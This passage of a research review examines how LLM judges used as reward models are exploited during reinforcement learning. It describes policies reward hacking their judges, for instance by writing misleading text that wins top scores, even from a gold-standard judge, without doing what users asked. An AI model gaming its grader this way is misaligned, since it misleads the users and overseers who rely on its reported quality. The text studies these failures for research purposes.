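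Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, try to correct for errors by estimating how often the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. They report gains with GRPO under both artificial and real errors. But correcting a pairwise judge's rewards with a single error rate for all pairs would help little, because this only shifts and rescales the two possible rewards, and GRPO's normalization removes both changes. A useful correction would have to identify which pairs have doubtful labels.

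### Gains from uninformative rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains almost no information. Shao and colleagues trained on the labels that Zhu and Kang rechecked, which were supposedly all wrong, and accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by up to 24%. Shao and colleagues suggested that training brought out ways of reasoning the model had already learned from its original training text.

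Zhu and Kang add two simpler causes. Some of the supposedly wrong labels were right, and once they had removed those, training on wrong labels gave about the same accuracy as rewarding any output that put its final answer in a box. If a model can solve many problems but often fails to state its answer in a readable form, almost any reward that encourages the form will raise its score. This probably also explains part of Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 4.8%, a starting score too low to reflect its mathematical ability. Model families differ in what they can already do and how often they show it, so the same uninformative reward can help one and not another.

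The gains have limits. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Training on random labels, such as whole numbers up to 1,000, left accuracy 7% to 28% below the untrained model's. GRPO's normalization may have made this worse. If one output in a group of 16 happens to match a random label, it gets an advantage of +3.87, so training strongly reinforces a wrong answer.

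Reports of models improving under empty rewards mostly concern Qwen models. Many reasoning judges are built on Qwen, so part of their improvement could have the same source. A judge may improve simply by finishing its assessment and stating a clear verdict. To test this, a second judge could be trained in the same way with labels assigned at random. If it improved as much as the first, the labels contributed nothing. None of the main judge papers appears to include this control. The doubt applies less to J1's gains on Llama models.

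A judge receives the same reward for matching a wrong label as a right one, so a rising reward during training doesn't show that the labels are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly rewarded answers. It also shows that audits, in which someone checks a sample for true correctness, can reduce such errors and increase correct answers even when they are partial. Auditing labels takes few resources compared with training. If a careful reader checks 100 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Preferences may have no true answer to check, but a second person's vote on the same pairs would at least measure the disagreement.

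## What happens when these judges train other models

Developers want judges mainly for training other models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and the judge's verdicts become its reward. A test on fixed pairs can't show how well this training will work, because the policy changes in response to the judge and soon writes answers unlike any in the test.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

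Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, but these judges compare answers in pairs. In their tests of R-Align, Lai and colleagues have the judge compare each of the policy's answers with a reference answer, which another model writes in advance, one per prompt. The policy's answer earns +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. An answer also gets −1 if it is more than 60% longer than a short reference or more than 40% longer than a long one.

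The answers in a GRPO group can also compete with one another. In the pairwise experiments of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins against the other answers in its group of $G$:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j\big].$$

In a group of eight answers, one that beats five of the other seven earns a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. A pairwise judge has 28 pairs to compare, whereas a judge that scores answers singly makes eight assessments. Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long as with the other. If the pairwise judge decides each pair once, the average reward in a group is always one half, regardless of the answers' quality, so the researchers tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

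### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a certain phrase makes the judge prefer an answer regardless of its quality, and the policy uses that phrase in one answer in a thousand. Testing the judge on the policy's ordinary answers would barely reveal the flaw. During training, however, the judge keeps preferring answers with the phrase, so the policy uses it more often. If each training step raises the phrase's odds by 1%, it takes about 470 steps to spread from 0.1% to 10% of answers, and only about 440 more to reach 90%. The judge's reward rises throughout this process, which researchers call reward hacking, so a developer who watches only the reward sees what looks like steady progress.

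A judge does more damage by overvaluing some bad answers than by undervaluing some good ones. The policy can learn to produce the bad answers, whereas undervaluing good ones makes it learn more slowly.

Training with a flawed checker can make a policy worse, as Aggarwal and colleagues found when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems whose answers are complex mathematical expressions. They had different checkers compare the policy's answers with the known ones. One checker, a small model built for this job, matched human judgments on 83% of a set of difficult cases. Training with it lowered the policy's average score over several benchmarks from 13.3 to 9.5. Training with GPT-OSS-120B, which matched human judgments on 95% of the same cases, raised the average from 13.3 to 31.8. About 17% of the answers the small checker accepted in the difficult cases were wrong, so the policy may have learned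 to write wrong answers that the checker accepts.

On a second set of problems, mostly with simple numerical answers, the choice of checker mattered much less, and the policies averaged between 28.7 and 30.5. All these checkers had access to the correct answer, which makes their task easier than comparing two essays.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Lai and colleagues compared two judges that look interchangeable on the usual tests. RRM-32B, the 32B Reward Reasoning Model, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, have these label accuracies:

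| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |

They then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge, using the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy with Qwen3-14B as its judge also kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues blame the poor quality of RRM-32B's reasons. Its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 is 59.0%, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B, and the gaps on the other two benchmarks are similar. Their explanation is plausible, but the judges also differ in size and training, and a single comparison can't separate these causes. The comparison does show that label accuracy on three benchmarks was not enough to tell a usable judge from a harmful one.

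### Policies trained with label-only and R-Align judges

In the next, better-controlled comparison, Lai and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with six judges: the 8B and 14B models, each before training as a judge, after training with the label reward, and after training with R-Align, which also requires a matching reason. They tested each policy on eight benchmarks. Five cover mathematics, science, code and instruction following, and have answers that a program can check. A language model grades the answers in the other three (WildBench, Arena-Hard v2 and MultiChallenge). The last two columns show the averages of the published scores for each kind of benchmark.

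| Judge used in training | All eight | Five with checkable answers | Three graded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, untrained as a judge | 58.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, label reward | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, untrained as a judge | 59.1 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, label reward | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

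Training a judge on labels alone brought little benefit here. Compared with the untrained judge, it lowered the policy's overall average by 0.5 points at 8B and raised it by 0.3 at 14B. R-Align beat the label reward by 2.1 points at 8B and 2.3 at 14B, and it did better on both kinds of benchmark.

None of the six judges improved the policy on questions with checkable answers. Every gain over the starting policy was on benchmarks graded by a model, so the evidence for R-Align depends partly on grades from other language models. The 8B label-only judge caused the largest drop, lowering the policy's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 67.6% to 58.3%. Lai and colleagues describe such losses as a known drawback of training on preferences. They also took their training prompts from Chatbot Arena, so most gains should be in conversation.

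Each row describes one policy. ByteDance warns in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, that reinforcement learning is so unstable that two runs can end as much as 10 points apart. A two-point difference between single runs is therefore weak evidence, but R-Align leads at both sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Predicting policy quality from a judge's scores

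Lai and colleagues also found that a judge's fidelity score, which counts only correct verdicts with the right reason, predicts the quality of the policy it trains better than label accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score's correlation with the policy's average score is 0.947, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy. The contrast is similar on the other two benchmarks.

These correlations come from seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. (Lai and colleagues don't list a score for RRM-32B's policy, but a value of about 54.8 reproduces the published correlations.) A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy. The intervals overlap, and both are too narrow because six of the judges come from only two base models and so are not independent.

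Much of the contrast between label accuracy and fidelity depends on RRM-32B, which has ordinary label accuracy but very low fidelity, and which trained a poor policy. Among the other six judges, label accuracy correlates with policy performance at 0.81 and fidelity at 0.90. For these six, fidelity correlates at 0.84 with policy scores on the model-graded benchmarks, but at only 0.32 with scores on checkable questions. The data therefore support using fidelity to spot a judge like RRM-32B, which label accuracy would miss, but they don't show that fidelity is better for choosing among ordinary judges.

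### The Qwen team's comparison

Wang and colleagues on the Qwen team ran a similar test with their own reward for reasons. They taught a 30B base model to follow simple instructions, then trained it further with one of two 30B judges, and measured the results on Arena Hard v2. Brackets show the published confidence intervals.

| Policy | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a judge | 41.1 (38.8 to 43.3) | 12.6 (11.0 to 13.9) |
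| Trained with the label-only judge | 62.0 (60.3 to 63.6) | 19.1 (17.5 to 20.9) |
| Trained with the judge also rewarded for reasons | 69.1 (67.5 to 71.0) | 21.2 (19.6 to 23.4) |

The difference in creative writing is too large to come from the choice of test questions. On hard prompts the intervals overlap, and the 2.1-point gain could be due to chance. The label-only judge achieved about three quarters of the total improvement in both columns, so the RRM-32B collapse did not recur here.

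Wang and colleagues suggest that creative writing benefits more because its prompts often contain small constraints, such as a required element or a strict word limit. A judge that doesn't check these constraints lets the policy ignore them. This fits the advertisement example, where o3-mini never counted the characters. But a language model grades the answers in Arena Hard v2, and a policy can learn to mislead such graders.

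### Testing judges against a gold standard

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from March 2026, is the most thorough study of this problem. In it, researchers at Meta and Yale treated GPT-OSS-120B as a gold-standard judge, meaning they took its scores as correct. They used its scores to train smaller judges, used those judges to train policies, and then had the gold-standard judge score the policies. If a policy's scores rise under the small judge but fall under the gold-standard judge, the policy is exploiting the small judge.

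Most of the judges score one answer at a time, from 0 to 9. The researchers built them from Qwen3 models and about 164,000 scored answers. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first imitated the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO, earning

$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

for a predicted score $\hat{s}$ when the gold-standard score is $s$. Like the label reward, this ignores the rationale. The policies came from one Llama and two Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and trained for up to 1,200 steps.

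Most policies trained by a non-reasoning judge eventually received the maximum score of 9 from that judge, while their gold-standard scores fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The researchers also tried penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point, but no penalty strength they tested helped.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Differences in accuracy don't explain the contrast. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on fixed answers (Krippendorff's alpha, times 100) and its policies' final gold-standard scores:

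| Judge | Agreement | Final scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | high |

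The 14B judge agreed with the gold standard more often than the better 4B judge, but the policies trained with it ended up far worse. This is stronger evidence against relying on fixed tests than the correlations in R-Align, because the researchers controlled where the labels came from and repeated the comparison with several policies.

The two judges trained by reinforcement learning alone are the most relevant test of whether correct labels are enough. They wrote out their reasoning, and at 4B their agreement was only 0.8 points lower than with imitation. Policies still exploited them much as they exploited the non-reasoning judges, so writing a rationale gave little protection by itself. Learning from the gold-standard judge's own reasoning did help, and longer reasoning helped more. When 8B judges imitated shorter versions of that reasoning, averaging about 43 or 200 tokens instead of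 980, the policies trained with them did worse on average, and those trained with the shortest-reasoning judge exploited it most severely.

### High scores for misleading answers

The researchers then read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently wrote text that misled the judge into giving high scores, rather than doing what the user asked. The gold-standard judge was misled too, even though its instructions warned about answers crafted to win high scores, and several stronger warnings made no difference.

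The same 8B policy also did well on Arena-Hard v2, which uses different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, came close to o3 on both parts of the benchmark, scoring 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. It too had learned to write misleading answers. The Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark, so the tactic doesn't transfer equally well from every starting model.

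These results make it much less likely that reasoning protects a judge from exploitation, because the policies exploited both kinds of judge. With a non-reasoning judge, they found faults that the gold-standard judge didn't share, so the gold-standard scores revealed the problem. With a reasoning judge, they got high scores from the gold-standard judge too, but those scores didn't mean that the answers were good. A reasoning judge that had imitated the gold-standard judge probably shared more of its faults, so a policy that learned to mislead one could mislead both. Imitation may also have made the reasoning judge resistant to simpler tricks, which would explain why the policies took so long to find one that worked.

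The finding is also a reason for caution about the two earlier comparisons. The Qwen team measured its policies only on Arena Hard v2, and much of R-Align's advantage comes from benchmarks of the same kind. Nothing suggests that those policies wrote misleading answers, and R-Align's policies still solved about three quarters of the AIME 2024 problems, which they couldn't have done just by misleading the judge. But a policy can solve mathematics problems correctly and still mislead the judge in conversation, and the published scores can't rule this out. Human graders could check for it by comparing a few hundred answers from each policy.

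### Judges in production models

ByteDance trained *Seed1.5-Thinking*, a 200-billion-parameter model from April 2025, with two kinds of judge. Neither quite matches the judges that the research papers study.

When a question has a reference answer, a checker model decides whether the policy's answer is equivalent to it. The first version replied yes or no immediately. The second reasons first, and ByteDance trained it by treating the check as a task with a verifiable result. ByteDance compared the two on 456 human-labelled cases, chosen because the first version handled them inconsistently. The reasoning checker was right 99.3% of the time and the first version 82.7%. This selection exaggerates the usual difference, and on the training examples both were right more than 98% of the time. ByteDance also argues that detailed reasoning makes the checker harder to exploit, but supports this with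 accuracy figures rather than a test of exploitation.

For creative writing, translation and role-play, a second model compares two answers, and the reward is the probability it gives to "yes" or "no". The description doesn't mention a written rationale. ByteDance found that comparing answers directly made training more stable than conventional reward models did, especially when one run mixed these tasks with mathematics, possibly because a probability stays between 0 and 1, like the checker's verdicts, while a scalar reward model sometimes gives extreme scores.

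### Retraining the judge on the policy's answers

Most judges learn from answers written by models other than the policy they will train, so they may never have seen the kinds of mistakes that policy makes. Aggarwal and colleagues address this with on-policy training, in which the judge learns to compare answers sampled from the policy itself before it trains that policy. They report that this produces better policies than using judges trained on other models' answers. The trained judge also beat judges that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

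This removes the initial mismatch, but the policy keeps changing after the judge's training ends. To keep the judge matched to the policy, a developer has to sample new answers, label them and retrain the judge, perhaps many times. A program can label answers to mathematics problems, but a person or a stronger model has to label essays and advice.

In the March 2026 experiments, the gold-standard judge, a stronger model, gave low scores to the answers that exploited the non-reasoning judges, so retraining those judges on its labels could teach them to reject such answers. But it gave high scores to the answers that misled the reasoning judges, so retraining on those labels would teach a judge to prefer the misleading answers even more.

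The researchers recommend training judges on misleading answers, updating their instructions and combining several judges. Combining judges may not be enough, because answers from one Llama policy misled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1. The researchers found the problem by reading the answers themselves, and people will probably also have to provide the first reliable labels for such answers.
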